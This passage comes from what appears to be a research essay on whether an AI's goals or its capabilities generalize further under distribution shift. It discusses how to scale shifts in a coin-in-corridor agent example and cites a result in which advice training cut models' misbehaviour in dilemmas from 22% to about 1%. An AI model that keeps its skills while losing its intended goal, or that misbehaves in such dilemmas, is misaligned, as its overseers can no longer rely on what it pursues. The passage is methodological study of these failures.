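Comparing how far capabilities and goals generalize requires a scale for the size of a shift, and reasonable scales can disagree. Moving the coin changes how two of the corridor's seven cells look, but it reverses the best action in all five inner cells. Changing the contrast alters how every cell looks but leaves the best actions the same. Suppose an agent loses its goal when the coin moves and its skill when the contrast changes. The goal then failed under the smaller shift if we measure by appearance, but under the larger one if we count how many best actions changed. A result would be convincing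 only if the two shifts kept the same order of size on several reasonable scales. Alternatively, experimenters could sample the shifts that a system meets in use and count how often each failure occurs, though the answer would then apply only to that use.

For language models, experimenters could train one copy on a new skill and another on a new value, with equal amounts of data, and test both in settings increasingly unlike the training. Chen and colleagues use a measure that would suit both, the fraction of the original model's shortfall from a perfect score that training removes. By this measure, the advice data removed about 95% of the shortfall in Kutasov and colleagues' dilemmas, lowering misbehaviour from 22% to about 1%. To complete the comparison, experimenters would need to measure how much of a skill taught with equally little data survives the same move from giving advice to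 acting.
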